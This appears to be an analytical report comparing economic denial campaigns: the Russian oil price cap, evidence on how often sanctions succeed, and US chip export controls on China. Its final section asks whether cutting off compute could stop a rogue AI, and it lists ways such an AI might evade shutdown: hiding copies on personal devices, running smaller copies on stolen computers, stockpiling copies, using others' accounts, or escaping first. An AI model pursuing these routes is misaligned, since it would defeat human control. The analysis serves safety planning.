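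The European Commission argues that the cap still limited Russia's gains. It estimates that without the cap Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude, and $10 billion to $15 billion more from oil products since March. The Commission is judging its own policy, and the $30 billion estimate looks too high if it also covers only the months since March. Russia would have lost more than $30 a barrel, but Urals sold for only slightly less than Brent in October. Spread over the whole period since December 2022, $30 billion would be about $6 a barrel, which is much more plausible.

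The Commission also thinks building the shadow fleet has cost Russia more than $10 billion. Over nearly four years that is about $2.5 billion a year, equal to 2.5% of its 2025 crude revenue. Russia can afford this, but it also pays for longer voyages. Before the war most of its seaborne crude went to nearby EU ports, but now China and India take more than 80% of it.

Ukrainian drones, rather than sanctions, have done some of the damage to Russia's oil trade. Drone attacks on refineries helped cut Russia's seaborne exports of oil products by about a third. The attacks also left Russia with more crude to export, which partly explains why its crude shipments held up.

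CREA wants a cap of $30 a barrel and calculates that full enforcement would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A $30 cap would reduce a price of $101.70 by about 70%, but it would apply only to the 37% of oil that Western-owned or insured tankers carried:

$$0.37\times 0.70\approx 26\%$$

Even a perfectly enforced price cap would have left Russia with about three-quarters of its seaborne oil revenue. Russia could reduce the loss by moving more of its oil onto shadow tankers.

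## How often do sanctions and blockades achieve their aims?

Published success rates for sanctions run from 4% to 56%, largely because researchers must judge whether each case succeeded, and they judge differently. For example, a price cap that cost Russia a quarter of its seaborne oil revenue would count as a success if the aim were to make its war in Ukraine more expensive, but as a failure if the aim were to end the war.

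### A third of cases, or hardly any

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases, from the First World War blockade of Germany to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets, aims or phases, so the count includes 204 outcomes.

Hufbauer and colleagues gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the attacker got what it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the marks and counted 9 or more as a success. A case with two marks of 3 therefore counts as a success, even though the attacker only partly achieved its aim. A case with 4 for the result and 2 for the contribution scores 8 and counts as a failure, because the result was mainly due to other causes.

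| Aim of the sanctions | Outcomes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Excluding cases with modest aims, the success rate falls to 30%. Most of these contests were also very unequal. In the median case, the attacker's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's, so the table is weak evidence about contests between economies of similar size.

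The marks depend on judgement. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the contribution that earns a score of 9 as "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in another. If a second reader lowered one mark from 3 to 2, the score would drop from 9 to 6 and the case would count as a failure instead of a success.

Pape reviewed the 40 successes claimed in the 1990 edition and accepted only five. He argued that force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. Five successes in the edition's 115 cases is a rate of 4%. His breakdown covers only the claimed successes, so it could not have raised the rate.

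If Pape had accepted the 18 cases that involved force, his rate would have been 20%. The treatment of force therefore explains about half of the gap between the two counts. Pape asked what sanctions achieve by themselves and deliberately left open whether they make force more effective, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped. Both counts would be roughly right if sanctions often help but are almost never enough by themselves.

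Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended their findings, and Pape held to his in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin thought that scholars in this debate were often talking about different things. His own standard was much looser than Hufbauer's, since he had argued in an earlier book that leaving a target worse off for refusing is already a partial success. Pape objected that sanctions could never fail by this standard, which is a good reason not to use it to calculate a success rate.

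Governments also impose sanctions to satisfy their own voters. An essay on Cato Unbound gives the example of President George H. W. Bush's mild measures against China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. Officials had little hope of changing Chinese policy. Hufbauer and colleagues do not count satisfying the public as success, so cases like this lower the success rate.

### How much the definition matters

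In a newer and much larger database, the success rate for the same set of cases varies with the definitions used. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published the rates in 2014, and *Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of online course notes, reproduces them. The database has 1,412 cases of threatened or actual sanctions, but 388 have no recorded final outcome.

| What counts as success | Successes | Rate if unknown outcomes are failures | Rate without unknown outcomes |
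|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives way or negotiates a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| Researchers' ratings of the settlement | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest. If many of the unknown cases are disputes that faded without a concession, the column with the lower rates is more accurate. A negotiated settlement is weak evidence of success, because the attacker may have given up more than the target did.

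### Threats that work

A target that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat alone. The attacker then never imposes them, so a study of only imposed sanctions misses the success. In an earlier version of Hufbauer's data, only about 4% of the observations were threats that weren't followed by sanctions.

Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions, and 40 give way at once. They impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give way later. Imposed sanctions have then succeeded 25% of the time, but the whole policy of threatening sanctions and imposing them if the threat fails has succeeded 55% of the time.

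Now suppose the threats become more believable, so that 10 of the 15 targets that gave way only after sanctions were imposed give way to the threat instead. Fifty targets then concede to the threat, and only five of the remaining 50 concede to sanctions. The success rate of imposed sanctions falls from 25% to 10%, although the same 55 targets concede in total. The targets left to study are the ones that had already decided they could withstand sanctions.

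This effect can also raise the measured rate, because governments may not bother to threaten opponents they expect to refuse, and those cases are then left out. The example applies only to coercion. An attacker that wants to reduce an army's fuel supply gains nothing from a threat unless the target changes course.

### What would have happened anyway?

Even a clear concession does not prove that sanctions caused it. To measure their effect, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Suppose a blockaded country's output falls from 100 to 70 during a war, while output in a similar country that is at war but not blockaded falls from 100 to 80. The blockade then accounts for about 10 of the 30 points lost.

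Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of economic pressure. Broadberry and Harrison describe five collapses in their case studies: France in 1814–15, the Confederacy in 1865, Germany in 1918 and 1945, and Japan in 1945. Each country was also losing a war on the battlefield, and Broadberry and Harrison conclude that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of economic pressure from those of defeat.

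Peacetime cases have similar problems. One of the case studies, by Vincent Geloso and Albrecht Ritschl, examines the Western embargo on communist countries after the Second World War. These countries fell behind technologically, as the embargo's designers intended, but central planning also held them back. Geloso and Ritschl find that planning did much more damage than the embargo, and that the embargo's effect on Cuba was close to zero.

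Governments in trouble are also easier to bring down. Hufbauer and colleagues rated each target's economic health and political stability from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Targets averaged 1.9 when sanctions succeeded and 2.1 when they failed. The researchers compare sanctions to cloud seeding, which may get credit for rain that was already coming.

Economic pressure mostly failed in the cases where its effect is easiest to isolate. The Confederacy tried to force Britain to support it by withholding cotton, but Britain could buy cotton elsewhere. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, but left out oil because Britain and France feared driving Italy towards Germany. In both cases the pressure was weak and no army backed it. Judging only by cases like these would therefore make economic pressure look less effective than it can be.

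Sometimes a war starts before sanctions have had time to succeed or fail. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably make Saddam Hussein withdraw, though it might take one to two years. An American-led coalition attacked in January, so nobody knows whether they were right. Their forecast looks doubtful because Iraq later resisted many demands during more than a decade of sanctions. But Saddam might have found it easier to give up Kuwait than to risk his hold on power.

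### Why denial and force work together

Broadberry and Harrison found no case since 1688 in which economic warfare alone could have won a long war. They argue that force makes economic pressure more effective in two ways. Fighting destroys weapons that the target has to replace from a weakened economy. Force, or a believable threat of it, also stops the target from escaping the pressure by conquering new suppliers or widening the war. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from supporting Cuba, so American sanctions had little chance of bringing down Cuba's government.

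In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded 19% of the time when attacker and target were already enemies, compared with 46% between friends. Seven of the nine successes against enemies involved military force or the threat of it. But four of those seven come from the Second World War, which is counted once for each of two aims against each of two targets. The seven successes would also be weak evidence that force helps if most of the failures involved force too.

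Harrison calls economic warfare and combat strategic complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an army can lose K tanks before it collapses. It loses F tanks a month in battle and receives P new ones, but the attacker stops a fraction d of production. If losses exceed replacements, the army collapses after:

$$T=\frac{K}{F-(1-d)P}\ \text{months}$$

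The table uses invented numbers. The army can lose 500 tanks, and its factories normally make 100 a month.

| Tanks lost in battle each month | Time to collapse, full production | Time to collapse, production halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 80 | never | 17 months |
| 120 | 25 months | 7 months |
| 200 | 5 months | 3.3 months |

Halving production never makes the army collapse if there is no fighting. It decides the war when the army loses 80 tanks a month, but shortens the war by less than two months when the army loses 200. Denial therefore makes the most difference when the two sides are closely matched, which fits its association with wars of attrition.

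Many historians think blockade and bombing shortened the world wars, and Harrison infers from this that blockade and battle are complements, each making the other more effective. That evidence is not enough, because a blockade could shorten a war just by adding its own damage to the damage done in battle. In the model, the two kinds of damage add up each month, but they become complements because the army cannot collapse until its losses exceed its replacements.

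Combat can also make denial possible, as when the Allies had to defeat the German fighter force before they could sustain their bombing of fuel plants. This is stronger evidence for the thesis because combat affected denial directly.

The eight case studies are not a representative sample. Broadberry and Harrison chose them to include both famous and neglected conflicts, and a threat that settles a dispute quickly is less likely to become a case study than a long war. They acknowledge that sanctions have occasionally worked quickly against small countries without powerful allies, but they count the attackers' overwhelming superiority as complementary force. That is reasonable, but it makes their thesis harder to disprove, because nearly every successful attacker is stronger than its target in some way.

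### Costs that build up slowly

A campaign can miss its stated aim and still do serious harm. Broadberry and Harrison think that observers who see a target carry on as normal often wrongly conclude that the campaign has had no effect. Each round of adaptation uses up some of the target's stocks and easy savings, so the next round is harder. Once civilians have little left to give up, the war effort begins to fail.

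Attacks also take time to build up. Harrison calculates that the Allies took 60 months of a 68-month war to drop the first half of the bombs they aimed at the German economy. An assessment made in the fourth year would have covered less than a tenth of the bombing.

Supporters of almost any failing campaign could use this argument, since they can always say that the damage is still accumulating. To test it, researchers would need to check whether stocks, investment and civilian consumption fell in the attacked economy, compared with a similar one, before military output did, and whether a second cut did more harm than an earlier one of the same size.

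The British comparison of bombed and spared German towns partly passes this test, because the loss of total output was more than twice the loss of war output. But the loss of war output shrank over time, which fits the argument only if civilian losses were growing meanwhile. Japan's war production rose for two years while its merchant fleet shrank, then fell sharply, which fits the argument. But its imports also fell further each year, and a deeper cut would have done more damage even if the effects of earlier cuts had not accumulated.

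Economic costs do not necessarily lead to political pressure. Harrison reports Aleksandra Peeva's study of the 2012 and 2018 Russian presidential elections. Western governments sanctioned selected Russian firms between the two elections, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Peeva found that having a sanctioned firm near a polling station raised support for Vladimir Putin by more than 1.5%, and that voters did not turn against him even where the firms had cut jobs.

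Attackers can also lose from these campaigns. Hufbauer and colleagues rated attackers' losses on a scale from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss), rather than calculating them in money. Their success score leaves this rating out, so a campaign can count as a success even if the attacker lost more than the target.

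## What have chip export controls done to China's access to computing power?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the most advanced chips for training and running AI models. This is the closest existing case to denying compute to a resourceful opponent. Pape judges coercion by whether the target concedes, but these controls mainly aim to reduce what China can do. They are better judged by how much computing power Chinese firms have lost and what those firms could have done with it.

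### Why the supply chain looked like a bottleneck

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, using software that also comes largely from American firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Its factories build each chip in layers on a disc of silicon, using lithography machines that print the pattern of each layer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and supplies data fast enough for the processor to keep working. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of this memory.

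ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in the world, a far larger share than the 45% of German and Austrian ball bearings that Schweinfurt made. All these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. The United States also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, so its rules can apply to chips that never enter the country.

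Chinese factories have made AI chips without the newest lithography machines. They used older ones, which can print fairly fine patterns by going over each layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips.

### Four years of changing rules

A news report carried by Head Topics, *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, gives much of the sequence below.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
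| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of chips above set performance limits, and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Lowers the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under them, and covers Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration declines to enforce it |
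| April to August 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows sales of the much stronger H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

The H200 licences had three conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026): China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, an American laboratory had to test them, and Nvidia had to pay a 25% tariff. From December 2025 to May 2026 officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to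 Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

The Chinese government was by then a bigger obstacle than the American one, because it did not want its companies to depend on American chips. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

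That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, that would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the rest as sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. That week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the best (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

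American officials have also disagreed with one another, much as British ministries did over trade with neutrals in 1915. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But the November rule came "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the announcement quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

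### Buying early and buying just under the limit

Chinese companies stocked up on chips whenever they expected tighter rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery the following year. The October 2023 rule took effect before Nvidia could deliver many of these chips, so stockpiling worked less well for orders placed late.

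Most of those orders were for chips that Nvidia had designed around the first rule, which covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia took its A100, cut the connection speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and sold it to China as the A800. It did much the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. The A800 and H800 computed as fast as the originals for AI work. Slower connections matter in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around them.

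In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is about 2,400. But the rule did not limit memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, and the H20 can read its memory faster than an H100 can.

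The practice continues. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. The total list price is over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card.

### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers have mostly sent banned chips through third countries. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because nobody tracks a chip after its first sale. British officials had the same trouble tracking cargoes bound for Rotterdam.

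Renting chips was easier, and it appeared to be legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office Kessler runs, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could instead pay a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to run its work and send back the results. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Southeast Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips.

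The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 rented capacity abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggled chips would supply another 7% (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). The forecast predates the latest rule, which targets both renting and smuggling.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. Most exports to Indonesia,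 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates.

BIS now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

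The rule still has gaps. It exempts systems that recommend videos and products, so a data centre has to know what its customers are computing. It adds up the chips in linked data centres, but a company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unlinked sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, but it would work for running a finished one.

Some Chinese developers have evidently used banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. The patterns indicate the type of chip, but not whether it was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

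### Chinese chips and Beijing's own embargo

Huawei, the telecommunications company, leads China's effort to replace Nvidia. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. As the official in charge of the controls, he had a reason to give a low estimate, but even several times as many chips would have fallen well short of Chinese demand. Huawei also got chips from abroad. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for it.

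Beijing has tried to guarantee Huawei and its Chinese rivals a market. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run their models on Chinese chips where possible. This is reallocation in Olson's sense, since it saves the best chips for the work where they are hardest to replace.

It has also made the shortage worse. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. Gas prices jumped in the same way when German users could not easily replace Russian gas. The price of H200s is strong evidence that Chinese demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, and that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute. But it reflects the combined effect of two embargoes, one American and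 one Chinese, and of rapidly growing demand for AI.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese developers have also found ways to use less compute. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its engineers activated only a small part of the model for each word, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and arranged the work so that the H800's slower connections caused little delay.

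The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of buying the chips. The H800 was also a powerful chip that the first rule had allowed. Many people still took DeepSeek's result as proof that the controls had failed, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

Efficiency helps a country under embargo less than it seems to, because rivals can use the same methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can apply them to all of its chips. Efficient training lets China do more with the chips it has, but does not by itself narrow the gap with the United States.

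### What longer denial did to Soviet computing

The United States had tried to deny computers to a rival before. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and Japan, and they met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc, under an informal agreement rather than a treaty.

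Soviet computing fell well behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next series. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for weapons.

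The controls on the Soviet Union were widely evaded. Smugglers brought in mainframes and advanced minicomputers through third countries, and officials overlooked most violations. Soviet buyers then wasted much of what they got. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines and bid against one another.

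*Hard Then, Harder Now* therefore argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry, by contrast, think CoCom broadly worked. The first view fits better with Geloso and Ritschl's finding that central planning did much more damage than the embargo as a whole. But a smuggled computer is harder to absorb when it arrives late and without spare parts or the maker's engineers, so the embargo probably made the planners' failures worse.

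Disagreement among allies weakened CoCom throughout its existence. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled its goods after their first export. European governments wanted to trade with the East, while Washington kept trying to lengthen the lists of restricted goods. By the late 1970s American officials wanted to control know-how as well as products, and a Pentagon report argued for restricting even commercial computers because using them prepared Soviet society for advanced technology. Longer lists meant that allies had to give up more sales and officials had to check more goods.

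In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment that helped make quieter submarine propellers. Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian part of the sale as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's registered the machines as an older, unrestricted model. American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987, and the United States punished both companies, which caused a quarrel with its allies Japan and Norway.

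China is better placed than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete for customers at home and abroad and can recruit engineers from firms like ASML and TSMC. China can also retaliate, because it supplies much of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In November it extended a pause on its own export restrictions on some of these minerals, but its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

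### How a large gap in compute becomes a small gap in models

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15%. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and they counted machines by location, so the Chinese share leaves out capacity rented abroad. The two countries look much closer on model quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

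These two findings are quite compatible. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If the two sides use equally good methods, the follower can train today what the leader could train this long ago:

$$\text{lag}=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

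If chips contribute a fourfold increase each year and better methods a threefold one, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimates, g is 12. A country with one-fifth of the leader's compute then lags by about eight months, and one with a tenth lags by 11. The result is close to Epoch AI's seven months partly by luck, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how many chips its best developer has, and followers can also learn from the leader's models. But when the leader moves this fast, even a severe chip shortage will look like a short delay.

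Suppose the new rule stopped both renting and smuggling, and China lost the 40% of its compute that the Institute for Progress expected from them. By the same formula, Chinese models would fall behind by only another two and a half months. But China would have enough compute for 40% fewer copies of any given model at once, or 40% fewer users. How widely a country can use AI is directly proportional to its computing power, while the quality of its best model depends on computing power much less. Governments and companies can also protect training by taking chips from other work, much as German officials protected arms factories after air raids. The lag between the best models is therefore the measure most likely to understate the damage.

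### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to H200 prices, Lau's reaction and the amount of computing that Chinese companies do abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy the same chips at home. Enforcement also costs the seller less than it cost the exporters who lost Soviet customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that it would lose nothing because enough other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If so, the chips that China doesn't get go to its competitors.

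None of this shows how much compute China would have had without the controls. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones and would probably have led anyway. The policy has also changed so often that Chinese firms have had repeated chances to stock up on chips.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* makes a broader case against the controls, arguing that they will weaken over time, as CoCom's did, because the lists grow, allies tire of lost sales and the target learns. The November rule already extends to Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf, and threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. China also has companies that can use what they obtain, and the United States needs Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms to keep refusing to sell to one of their largest customers.

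The controls have probably deprived China of a lot of computing power but set back the quality of its best models by only a few months. It is harder to tell whether they will leave China with a stronger chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in selling there, but Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that Chinese leaders agree with him. More customers give Huawei money and experience, which should help it in the long run. They help it much less now if its suppliers cannot make more chips. Whether the suppliers can do so depends on the controls on lithography machines and memory, which Washington has relaxed far less than those on Nvidia's chips.

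## Would denying computing power to a rogue AI work better or worse than these campaigns?

Chip export controls try to slow down a country that owns data centres and can build more. A rogue AI would own nothing at first, so its copies would run on machines that belong to companies, governments or private individuals, and any owner who found a copy could switch the machine off. Nobody has yet had to cut off an AI that was working to keep itself running, so the evidence consists of proposals, exercises, a few recent incidents and comparisons with earlier campaigns.

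### The proposals

Governments could shut down known data centres, make cloud companies check who their customers are, track advanced chips or, as a last resort, cut off electricity or networks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists these and many other measures, and grades most of them by technical readiness. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means nobody has even a working prototype. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

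| Measure | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting known data centres | Controls at the site, including switches that turn chips off | High |
| Tracking chip shipments | Records from makers and distributors of where chips go | High |
| Controls built into chips | Chips that report their location or refuse unauthorised work | Low |
| Restricting personal computers | Limits on sales of powerful consumer chips, and monitoring of some | Low |
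| Customer checks | Cloud companies confirm who is renting their machines | Not graded |
| Cutting power or networks | Shutting down parts of the grid or disabling electronics over a wide area | Not graded, and possibly not feasible |

A high grade means only that the technology exists, and governments also need the legal power to use it. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would help while a system was still running on its developer's machines, but an order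 to the developer could not stop a copy running on someone else's machines.

Customer checks would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent new machines. Barnett and colleagues would extend these checks to online financial services and job platforms, since the AI would need money to pay the rent.

The most ambitious kind of chip control is an operating licence, which would make a chip stop working unless it had valid authorisation. The Center for a New American Security proposed this in 2024. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that versions of the technology exist but would need much stronger protection against tampering. Chips that companies have already bought would lack the technology. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, even if every new chip needed a licence,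 unlicensed chips would still provide about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of that period.

The last-resort measures look much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined three of them. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but nobody knows how well the pulse would work against shielded equipment, and it could start a nuclear war. Shutting down the internet completely is probably not feasible because it has so many alternative routes. Special AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for machines, but they might get out of control themselves. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable against a system that had spread around the world.

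### What an AI needs to keep operating

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term "survival dependencies" for the infrastructure that an advanced AI needs: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. A system would need all five to operate globally, though some could be enough to keep it going in one region. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much a shutdown would harm people, with electricity last.

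The proposed responses fall into three classes. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down power and production over wide areas, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class only when the damage from the AI exceeds roughly what the response would cause. That is sensible if officials count the damage they expect, but they will wait too long against a fast-growing system if they count only the damage already done.

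Gruetzemacher also sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how far they have spread. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions.

| Type of system | Capability | Spread | Likely effect of cutting off compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Low | Small | Stops it at one site |
| Recently escaped system | High | Small so far | Stops it if operators act within a short period |
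| Swarm of simple agents | Low to moderate | Wide, including personal devices | Reduces it but probably doesn't eliminate it |
| Entrenched rogue AI | High | Deep inside critical infrastructure | Does little without severe harm to society |

### How could an AI adapt?

Each of the ways in which countries adapted has a possible counterpart for an AI, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

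| What countries did | What a rogue AI might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Use smaller models or more efficient methods | Observed in AI companies, inferred for a rogue AI |
| Reallocation | Keep its remaining compute for the most important work | Inferred |
| Stockpiling | Store copies, money or access to machines in advance | Conjecture |
| Smuggling and third countries | Use other people's accounts, human helpers or a friendly state | Use of others' accounts observed, the rest conjecture |
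| Reconstitution | Restart stored copies when machines become available | Inferred |
| Striking first | Escape or attack before the cutoff | Conjecture |

AI companies regularly find ways to do more with less compute, as DeepSeek did under the chip controls. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might work out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. A smaller copy would usually be less capable. The AI could instead run the same model more slowly, but it would then lose some of its speed advantage over the people looking for it.

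Reallocating resources could be easier for an AI than for a government. Soviet ministries bid against one another for the same smuggled computer, whereas copies of one model might agree more readily on which tasks to drop, provided they could still communicate. Cutting networks would therefore make it harder for the copies to share the remaining compute, much as damaged railways made it harder for Germany to distribute its remaining supplies.

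Stockpiling would work differently, because unused processing time can't be saved for later. A system could store copies of itself, which take up disk space but do not run down as a fuel stock does. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides parts of itself on many personal devices before it loses its data centres. It would run very slowly on those devices, but it could wait there until better machines became available.

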